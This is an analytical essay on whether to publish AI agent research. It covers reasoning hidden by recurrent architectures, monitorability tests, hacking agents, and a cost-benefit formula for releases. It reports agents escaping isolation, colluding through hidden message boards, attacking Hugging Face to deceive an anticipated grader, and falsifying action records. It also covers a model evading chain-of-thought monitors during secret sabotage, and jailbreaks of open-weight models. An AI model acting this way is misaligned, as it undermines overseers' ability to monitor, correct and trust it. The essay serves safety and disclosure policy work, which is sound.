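The four companies that told METR their models did not reason in neuralese were describing only the models they had at the time. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model passes information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This saves computing power, but some of the reasoning no longer appears as text. A model with 100 layers that ran through all of them three times could do about 300 steps in sequence between tokens.

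Researchers disagreed about how much this matters. Greenblatt told Tech Brew that it could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model design, pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model also does more computation between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that extra loops presumably stop helping at some point, and that OpenAI has probably limited them so that Astra's hidden reasoning is not much deeper than that of existing models. But it still considers the architecture a step towards models that do more of their thinking out of sight.

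The answer depends on how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words, which outsiders usually cannot check. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified information on how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, or hidden communication between copies of a model. Its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to approximate the amount of hidden reasoning a model can do, based on an idea from Google DeepMind.

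### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most alignment tests, but that its reasoning revealed substantially less. OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

One set of tests measures how well a model can control its own reasoning. The model gets a question and an instruction about how to write its thoughts, such as to use only lowercase letters. A model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. For chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

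OpenAI was quite confident that changes to the architecture did not explain this, and fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. Astra's control increased over the course of reinforcement learning, along with its ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the tasks Astra could do this way may have become about ten times longer. This is the best evidence so far for Habryka's forecast that models would internalise their reasoning, and it suggests that banning new architectures would not be enough to prevent that.

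When Astra had not been told to hide anything, its chains of thought were often short or nearly empty and left out evidence that a monitor needed. In longer chains of thought, most of the difference between Astra and Sol disappeared. It remained in two tests, where something in the prompt had influenced Astra's answers but its reasoning gave a plausible explanation unrelated to that influence.

OpenAI also told Astra to carry out secret sabotage while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at escaping monitors that read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system did less well because it sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team at once. But when a task required written reasoning, Astra did not seem able to conceal that reasoning in unrelated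 text.

A fall in visible misbehaviour is harder to interpret when a model's reasoning reveals less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. The monitors relied on the chain of thought, so Astra's lower count could partly be due to reasoning that revealed less. But Astra also did better on tests based on actions. When OpenAI planted a forbidden target next to extremely hard hacking tasks, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

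The AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tests whose instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, so it is unclear how it would behave outside a simulation.

OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring weaken further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

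When a model's reasoning has become less informative, developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable (2026)* reports that explicit training can make chains of thought more useful to a monitor, both in such models and in others. Its experiments do not establish whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

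Most of this evidence concerns one agent at a time. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by reading what the agents had written.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that the task is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave one another messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

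Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking in. But they inferred from the paper on ExploitGym that a grader would read the record of each run and reject data obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. They instead set up large projects to deceive the grader they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked.

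The investigators discovered this mistaken belief because the agents had written it down. Without the chains of thought, the attack could easily have looked like an attempt to steal answers. Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One considered it malicious and stayed out, but over 90% of those already active on the message board joined in.

The reasoning was much less useful for preventing the attack than for explaining it. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the 1,300 or so that the investigators received averaged two million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need about 65 years to read them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000, and spot-checked what they could. Sol made errors and often adopted the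 viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Sol also ran about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Reading each agent's steps would not have been enough in any case, because the plan was spread across the group. One agent found working credentials, others gained deeper access, and coordinators assigned tasks. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn something. Christiano's argument assumes that people design the connections between a system's parts, but these agents invented their own, including mailboxes, vetoes and signed messages. The investigators struggled to understand many of the messages without a lot of context.

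In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified records of actions, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning. The investigators were not sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models had not learned to adjust it for a grader. If so, this supports Korbak and colleagues' advice to be careful about rewarding the reasoning directly.

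The attack shows that writing messages in plain language makes a large group of agents safer only if someone can read the messages in time and work out what the group as a whole is doing. The agents involved ran on models trained with reinforcement learning, so the attack does not show how the kind of agents Christiano preferred would have behaved.

### Research that preserves readable steps, and research that erodes them

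In 2023, researchers could reasonably assume that most work on scaffolds encouraged developers to build agents from readable steps. Now they have to check whether a particular piece of work does.

Scaffolds still help when they divide a task into parts that a person can check, keep records that the agent cannot change, or let a weaker model do work that would otherwise need a stronger one. Research on monitoring has an even clearer benefit. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions. Astra's results show why developers need to repeat such tests with every model. Measures of hidden reasoning and methods that train models to explain themselves also favour readable steps.

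Architectures that move reasoning out of the text tend to make agents less safe, as do training methods that reward long tasks only for their results, especially if they also penalise long reasoning to save computing power. Large suites of automatically graded tasks can also do harm, because a grader with bugs may teach a model to cheat. Automatic search for better scaffolds has mixed effects. It produces prompts and code that people can read, but it selects them for their scores, and people may not understand why a successful change works.

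Methods for coordinating hundreds of agents could be the most misleading case, since every message may be in plain English while no person can follow the whole exchange. Publishing such a method would make supervision harder unless it came with a practical way to see what the group is trying to do.

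## When the danger is misuse or automated AI research

Christiano's argument that progress on agents does little harm was mainly about AI takeover, and it is much weaker for deliberate misuse. An agent that plans in plain English is easier to supervise, but a criminal who runs one does not want to stop it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) discusses hacking agents that ask a person to approve their actions. This protects an honest user from accidents, but a malicious user will simply approve the attack. Slower progress later also does little to help a hospital that loses its records this year. For misuse, whether to publish depends mostly on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

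### Who gains from a publication

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker and waits for a fix before publishing. Critics, also drawing on computer security, replied that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

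Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons about software flaws apply so easily to AI. They list the factors that decide which side a publication helps more:

- *Counterfactual possession.* Attackers may be able to discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Publication then adds little to the danger. The same test applies to defenders, who gain little from a warning about something they already know.
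- *Absorption and application.* Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it.
- *Solutions.* A defence has to exist, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost.

Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and model weights help people who could not afford the training.

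The case for openness is stronger for software flaws because a maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are also hard to change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they did not weigh this against the other benefits of open science.

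Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that a researcher may as well publish because another group soon will. Every researcher in the field can say this, so they think researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make. Suppose ten teams find the same hacking method within two months. Each can truthfully say that its own silence would delay the method's release by only a few weeks, even though the silence of all ten might delay it by a year. Considering the whole field is the right way for a conference to set its rules, but it is less useful to a team that knows the other nine will publish, because its silence would then protect hardly anyone.

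### One hacking agent, factor by factor

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that breaks into systems through known flaws their owners have not yet patched. According to The Stack, the agent used GPT-4 and succeeded on 87% of 15 flaws when given the public description of each, and on 7% without it. Every other model the researchers tried failed on all 15.

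Attackers could probably have built a similar hacking scaffold in 2024 if they had known it was worth trying, and they need much less skill now. Happe and colleagues point out that people with no security training can ask a model to write hacking tools for them. Anyone who can run a published scaffold can therefore probably get a model to write one, so few attackers are left who could use a published scaffold but couldn't produce their own. The equivalent group for model weights is still large, because hardly any criminals can train a strong model but many can download one.

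In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the restrictions on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). An attacker can run GLM-5.2 privately without depending on Z.ai, whereas one using Fang and colleagues' agent in 2024 would have depended on OpenAI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the next version's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

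An agent can also become more dangerous after publication. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise, an agent that hacks company networks, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models released around the end of 2025. A researcher might reasonably have judged such an agent too weak to be dangerous and published it, then been unable to stop somebody from connecting it to a much stronger model.

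If a researcher plans to publish a program that exploits one flaw, the maker of the affected software can patch it first. But when an agent can look for flaws in any software, there is no single maker to warn. If the agent runs on a closed model, the model's developer can protect everyone at once by refusing the agent's requests, though this doesn't work for open-weight models. Defenders can also run the agent on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds, as long as they have access to the agent and can patch the software. This defensive use makes the case for publication stronger for hacking agents than for agents that deceive people, such as the one ARC Evals tested on a phishing task in 2023.

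### What researchers release

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, reviewed 54 papers that introduced autonomous hacking agents built on language models. They looked at whether each paper released its agent, whether it recognised dual use (that the same work can serve attackers and defenders), and what it did about this:

| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
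| Released source code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts but released no code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld code or restricted access, citing security | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |
| Recognised dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 8 | 15% |
| Gave defenders any advice, including general advice | 17 | 31% |

The first four rows add up to all 54 papers. About four times as many papers recognised the danger as did something concrete about it. By contrast, 91% described precautions to keep the agent from damaging the laboratory or its test systems. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer how. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make their agent more open to abuse.

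The review covers only what the papers report, so it cannot show whether some of the 23 teams that did not mention availability kept their code private as a precaution. But openness and caution did not conflict much in this sample. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 11 offered a countermeasure or at least general advice, compared with 7 of the 27 that released neither. Most of the papers predate the large security conferences' 2026 rules. USENIX Security, for example, now requires papers to describe mitigations or list the risks they leave unmitigated. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will help much, since authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm without preventing any.

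Fang and colleagues showed OpenAI their findings before publication. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts to the public, so they offered the prompts only on request. The Stack reports that the security researcher Chris Rohlf complained about this. Without the prompts, readers could not properly check how much of the 87% came from GPT-4's own ability. Other hacking agents have the same problem. A later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) found neither code nor prompts for several of the best-known ones. Checking matters because an agent's results can be misleading. Liu and Han, for example, had to discard runs in which coding agents had fetched the published repair from the internet.

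DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, took the opposite approach in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA had the seven finalists release their systems as open source, so anyone can run them to check what they can do. In the final round, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

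Both decisions are defensible, because the agents differ in how much they help defenders. The owner of a system with a known flaw mostly needs to install the patch, and an agent that exploits the flaw gives them little more than a reason to do it sooner. The finalists' systems find flaws the owner doesn't know about and also write the patches. Attackers can use the part that finds flaws but have little use for the part that repairs them. Shevlane and Dafoe had suggested that researchers make a release favour defenders in this way, by putting extra work into defensive tools.

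### Can defenders keep pace?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues count about five months before an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had similar abilities. Z.ai held back that model's weights for two weeks and let some security companies use it first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

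The lag between a closed model and an open one of similar ability is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag from tests of specific skills and from attacks on simulated company networks. The other estimates below come from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

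| Tests | Leading open model | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 |

The last figure is the time from Mythos 5's release in June to the release of Kimi's weights in November. AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July, though both open and closed models have improved. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had advanced so far that the dispute about restricting Mythos no longer mattered. That was slightly premature. The best open model AISI tested around then, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the limited release did give defenders some time.

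Defenders used this time unevenly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to the company's public count as quoted in Openwall (2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 202 fixed findings after five months. Anthropic wrote in an update, quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The systems in DARPA's final repaired most of the planted flaws they found, so fixing the code may not be the hardest part. A maintainer still has to check that a reported flaw is real and that the repair breaks nothing else.

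These numbers overstate the backlog. VulnCheck counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, so it doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine. Anthropic later lowered several totals and explained in *About this dashboard* that many of the reports had been duplicates. Maintainers still had to read those duplicates.

Organisations with more staff did much better. Happe and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

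Until people install a patch, it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Firefox fixes that were public in the source code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Mythos Preview turned eight into working attacks on the affected component, the first in under an hour. By October an open-weight model could do something similar. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet shipped, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, but a hospital can't update its medical devices nearly that often.

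Attacks have so far grown less than these tests might suggest. Open Source Security (2026) reports that far more flaws were on record in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but that the number attackers exploited was not growing. GLM-5.3 was not yet available during that period. In October, many critical flaws were disclosed at once, and the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency responders were strained and takes this as a sign that the system was working.

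Defenders with security staff and automatic updates can probably keep pace if they have a head start of about five months, or around 20 of Firefox's weekly updates. Small open-source projects and owners of devices that are hard to update currently can't. They would benefit most from a longer delay, but withholding an ordinary hacking scaffold wouldn't delay attackers much, because they can easily make their own. Withholding would help more if the research made open-weight models much better at hacking.

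Restricted access also hinders defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. The company used an open-weight model instead, as Happe and colleagues report.

### Agents that speed up AI research

A research agent can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their reasoning also covers people who use a technology carelessly. The most important example here is AI companies that hand their research over to agents. In such cases, the best defence may be to fix the technology itself, before publication if possible.

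*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could improve itself quickly. Agents might find better algorithms, which would make the agents better at finding the next ones. Or a model might write its own training examples, learn from them, and then write better examples. Clymer and colleagues call both ideas speculative and are very unsure whether either would lead to rapid improvement.

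If it did, they expect two main problems. One is adaptation lag, in which governments and safety teams prepare for older models while a company already runs much stronger ones. When they wrote, government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track the ones companies used internally. The other is proliferation, because a stolen model that does AI research could keep improving without a large team of human researchers, while an ordinary stolen model would only have the abilities it had when it was taken.

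Agents could also sabotage the research they do, for example by falsifying safety experiments. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to understand the important details of how agents train and test new models, even when the agents do most of the work.

### Why the lost time may not come back

Publishing a better prompt early leaves one fewer easy improvement to find later, but an agent that does AI research speeds up the search for all the remaining improvements, including those nobody has thought of yet.

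Suppose a published research agent makes the whole field 10% faster, and others would have built an equally good one 60 days later. In those 60 days, the field does 66 days of work at the old pace. It ends the period six days ahead of where it would have been, and it keeps the algorithms and experimental results behind that lead. The lead shrinks later if an influx of people arrives who would have found the same things anyway. When agents do the research, a better agent brings much of that influx forward, so less of the lead is lost later.

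AI can speed up AI research without making progress accelerate, because the remaining problems may also get harder. If each doubling of AI's abilities makes research 1.5 times as fast and the remaining problems 1.25 times as hard, the time per doubling shrinks by a sixth at each step, from 12 months to 10 and then to 8.3. If research instead becomes 1.25 times as fast and the problems 1.5 times as hard, the time per doubling grows by a fifth at each step, from 12 months to 14.4 and then to 17.3. The six-day lead would remain in both cases, but it matters more in the first because more progress happens each day.

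Work that agents cannot do limits how much they speed up research. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, the project would go only twice as fast. A shortage of chips for experiments would also limit the speedup, and some of the lead might be lost if the extra ideas had to wait to be tested.

Measurements suggest that agents have automated part of AI research but still do poorly on the rest. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed is the strongest evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development significantly. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could "not yet" automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In METR's November tests, none of the evaluations that models designed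 were useful to its staff. Companies can already use agents to speed up coding and experiments with a clear score, but research that depends on judgement seems to be limiting further acceleration. A published method for improving agents' judgement could therefore accelerate AI more than another coding scaffold would.

### Who should see a research agent first

Academics publish research agents more freely than hacking agents. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, mostly in AI. Code was available for 83% of them, about twice the share among the hacking agents in Happe and Cito's review, but only 38% had public random seeds or run records, which are needed to reproduce a result. None of the systems based on language models had been independently confirmed to complete a full research cycle with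 a valid result. Many of these releases have therefore probably done little to speed up AI so far, though a stronger model could change that, as it did for Cochise.

A general research agent is likely to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, unless its designers build it for safety work. Agents make the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check a benchmark score more easily than a claim that a model is trustworthy. Safety researchers also have fewer chips.

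Researchers who build a hacking agent usually tell the model's developer first, as Fang and colleagues did, because the developer can block misuse. But if the agent automates AI research, the developer has the chips and the commercial motive to use it immediately. An outside team that privately shares such a design with a leading AI company may cause most of the acceleration it hoped to avoid by not publishing. The team could instead share the agent's scores with the public and governments, which would help society adapt sooner, and withhold the design from developers as well as the public.

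A company that invents a research agent will use the agent whether or not it publishes the research. Secrecy slows only the company's rivals and adds to the concentration of power that supporters of mutual disclosure fear. Clymer and colleagues ask such a company to tell its government quickly when AI-accelerated research creates a potentially catastrophic risk, including risks from models it has not released. They do not ask it to publish its software, which they want it to guard against theft.

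## Judging a particular piece of research

A team that builds a research agent can have good reasons to publish the agent's scores and keep its design private. The team should therefore decide about each result separately, even within one project. A result here means anything a reader could use by itself, such as a table of scores, a set of transcripts, a scaffold or a training method. A single rule for a whole organisation is easier to follow, but it treats a sentence added to a prompt the same way as a new training method.

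*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a new agent that Thomas Broadley wrote, based on GPT-4, soon after ARC Evals published its 2023 report. The agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed. Broadley was torn about whether to release the code. Better scaffolds seemed to speed up capabilities as much as alignment, but any programmer could easily have reproduced this one, so Broadley thought releasing it was perhaps fine.

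A drawback of separate decisions is that individually harmless releases can add up. A suite of graded tasks, a table of scores and a list of failures might together let someone rebuild a scaffold the team is withholding. The team therefore has to consider each new release alongside everything it has already published.

### Five questions

The evidence about agents suggests five questions to ask about a result.

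1. What does it add beyond the best public work? A weak comparison makes almost any scaffold look important. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, list leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A scaffold that beat Claude Code by ten points would still have trailed six others.
2. How soon would others find it? One commenter on Christiano's essay thought this should come before everything else. If the public is about to build a crude, destructive agent anyway, testing one in a laboratory first does little harm. Building a better one that nobody else would have tried is much harder to defend.
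3. Does it need readable steps, or replace them? A result that helps people follow an agent's reasoning can be worth publishing even if it speeds up the field a little.
4. Who gains most? The answer depends on which models the result works with, and on whether readers need chips, money or skill to use it.
5. Does its value survive partial release? If governments need only the scores, the team can give them the scores without the scaffold.

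If a result adds little and others would soon find it, it doesn't need a long investigation. The last three questions matter when publication would really change what people can do.

### An evaluation report

Suppose an evaluator has tested a new model and wants to publish its scores and describe each common failure. METR (2026) published such a report, comparing Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. In one task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them.

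A developer who reads METR's description of the failure can fix it by adding a line to a prompt. Anthropic would probably have noticed the problem soon anyway, because many people use Claude Code. A small developer might have taken longer, but the fix helps little outside tasks with limited queries. The description also does not encourage anyone to make an agent's reasoning unreadable. If anything, it shows why readable steps are useful, since METR found the failure by reading what the agent had done.

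Governments and outside researchers gain most from such a report if they can tell how hard the evaluator tried. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. A reader who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate the model. The report should therefore describe the scaffold and the effort put into it, even though this helps builders slightly.

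Full transcripts are a different matter. Lee and colleagues built a system in which a coding agent reads about earlier scaffolds and writes better ones. They tried it with three amounts of information on a text-classification problem. In every version the agent could see the earlier scaffolds' code and scores:

| What else the agent could read | Median accuracy of its scaffolds | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
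| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Automatically written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full transcripts of the runs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Transcripts helped the agent a great deal, but summaries barely helped. This is good evidence for treating the two differently. However, the task was classifying text, which is much simpler than most agent work, and an expert's explanation of a failure may be more useful than an automatic summary.

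Published transcripts can also end up in training data. Anthropic found that training a model on text about reward hacking could make it more likely to reward hack. The experiment used up to 150 million tokens, and later training removed the effect. A few published examples are therefore unlikely to matter, though a large archive might.

The evaluator should publish the scores, a description of the scaffold and the failures, and a few illustrative transcripts. It can reserve the rest for people who want to check its conclusions.

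### A general scaffold that gains ten points

Suppose a team has a scaffold that solves ten percentage points more coding tasks than the best public one. The team should first check that the gain is real. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the public results for SWE-bench Verified and found that only 8.8 points separated the first entry from the thirtieth, so a ten-point lead would be very large. But when developers submitted the same scaffold with the same model more than once, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three submissions of one scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, probably in part because the developers changed the scaffold between submissions.

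The gain might also disappear with another model. Liu and colleagues found pairs of scaffolds whose ranking reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. If the team found its scaffold by automatic search, the scaffold may suit only the tasks used in the search, a problem that *HarnessCompass* calls search-task overfitting. The team should repeat the test with several models on tasks it has not used before.

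Even a real gain may not bring many new abilities. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites a study which found that sensible changes to prompts, tools and checks often made agents more robust but didn't consistently enable them to solve the remaining hard tasks. Robustness still matters on long projects. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step project 36% of the time, and at 98% it finishes 67% of the time.

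Others are searching for the same improvements. Lee and colleagues' system typically tries about 60 scaffolds in a search that takes only a few hours. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 74.7% for one of the two hand-built scaffolds it started from. They searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which inflates the result. *HarnessFlow* (2026) has since presented another way to search over whole scaffolds when each test is expensive. A ten-point gain is much larger than the one Lee and colleagues found, so others might take longer to find it, but nobody knows how much longer.

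Users of cheap models may gain the most. *GVS5H* (2026) tested a scaffold that plans, brainstorms and delegates work. The scaffold improved every model tested both with and without it, at roughly three times the cost. It also let Qwen3.8-27B, which people can run on their own machines, slightly outperform Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a little less money. The baseline was a single request to a model, so the gain over a good existing agent would have been smaller. A scaffold like this can make steps more readable if it divides work into parts that a person can check, but not if it mainly produces more messages than anyone could read.

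#### The sum

The team can now estimate whether publication is worth it, using the formula *rv* − 1 for the net value of a day of acceleration. It needs two more quantities. Let *a* be the number of days by which publication brings dangerous AI forward, and let *b* be any benefit apart from timing, such as a better understanding of what current models can do. Measured in days now, the value of publishing is

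*a*(*rv* − 1) + *b*.

Suppose others would find the scaffold in 60 days. Most progress in AI does not depend on it, so suppose that every 20 days of having it early brings dangerous AI forward by one day. Then *a* is 3. Let the clawback *r* be 0.1, because companies already invest heavily in coding agents. Let a later day be worth two days now, and let *b* be half a day. The result is 3 × (0.2 − 1) + 0.5 = −1.9, so the team should not publish.

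These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and a different guess can reverse the answer:

| Change to one input | Value of publishing, in days now |
| --- | --- |
| No change | −1.9 |
| Others would find it in 10 days instead of 60 | +0.1 |
| Clawback is 0.5 instead of 0.1 | +0.5 |
| A later day is worth 4 days now instead of 2 | −1.3 |

With the other inputs unchanged, publishing breaks even if others would find the scaffold in 12.5 days, if clawback is about 0.42, or if a later day is worth about 8.3 days now. The last two conditions seem unlikely for coding agents in late 2026. It is quite possible that others would find the scaffold in less than two weeks when several groups are running automatic searches, so the team should put most of its effort into estimating that delay. For a neglected area of agent work, clawback might matter just as much.

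The benefit *b* also affects the result. If *b* is zero, a shorter delay reduces the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. A team that cannot name anything outsiders would learn from its scaffold has no reason to publish it except its users' convenience and its own reputation.

Publishing only the score is a possible compromise, although other teams would learn from it that there is something to find. This matters less if the best public scaffold is already far behind what companies use privately. Lee and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce the highest score for Claude Opus 4.6 from the code its developers had published, which suggests that the developers had withheld something.

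A team with an ordinary coding scaffold can publish it if similar work appears every few weeks and outsiders would learn something from it. If a scaffold's gain comes from a surprising idea that nobody else seems to be pursuing, the team should keep the design private and let an evaluator confirm the score.

### A hacking scaffold

The team cannot use the same calculation for a scaffold that breaks into computer systems, because slower progress later does not help the victims of break-ins this year.

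Suppose the scaffold finds weaknesses in company networks somewhat better than public scaffolds do. Attackers can already get similar agents elsewhere. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone used an open-source scaffold to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance, and that the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model came to light the same month. These cases show that some attackers are willing to use agents and did not need this team's scaffold to do so.

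The team should test the scaffold with both the best open-weight model and the newest closed one. The open model test shows what an attacker could do now without a company watching. Open models have recently been around five months behind closed ones at hacking, so the closed model test gives a rough idea of what the same attacker could do by next spring. Happe and colleagues also recommend testing at least two models to help readers separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

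Readable steps do not restrain a criminal, so the balance depends mostly on whether defenders can use the scaffold quickly.

The team can keep much of the research's value with a partial release. It can publish success rates for each type of weakness, tell defenders what would have stopped the agent, and release any part that repairs software. Withholding the attacking part is worthwhile mainly if that part makes the best open-weight model much more dangerous. In that case, the team should share it only with defenders who can act on it.

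### A training method that moves reasoning out of text

The last case is a method that trains a model to do most of its thinking in internal numbers instead of words. If it gave the same accuracy on long tasks with much less computing, developers would want it for the savings alone.

OpenAI already uses recurrent depth in one of its models, so the general idea is public. A detailed recipe would still greatly help companies that have not made it work, including developers of open-weight models. Finding a recipe themselves could take months because each attempt involves training a model, whereas a search for a better scaffold can finish in an afternoon.

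The calculation used for the coding scaffold is misleading here because this method replaces readable steps. That calculation counts only how soon dangerous AI arrives and assumes that publication does not change how safe that AI is. If developers adopt the method, monitors lose information for as long as it stays in use, and a later slowdown would not bring that information back.

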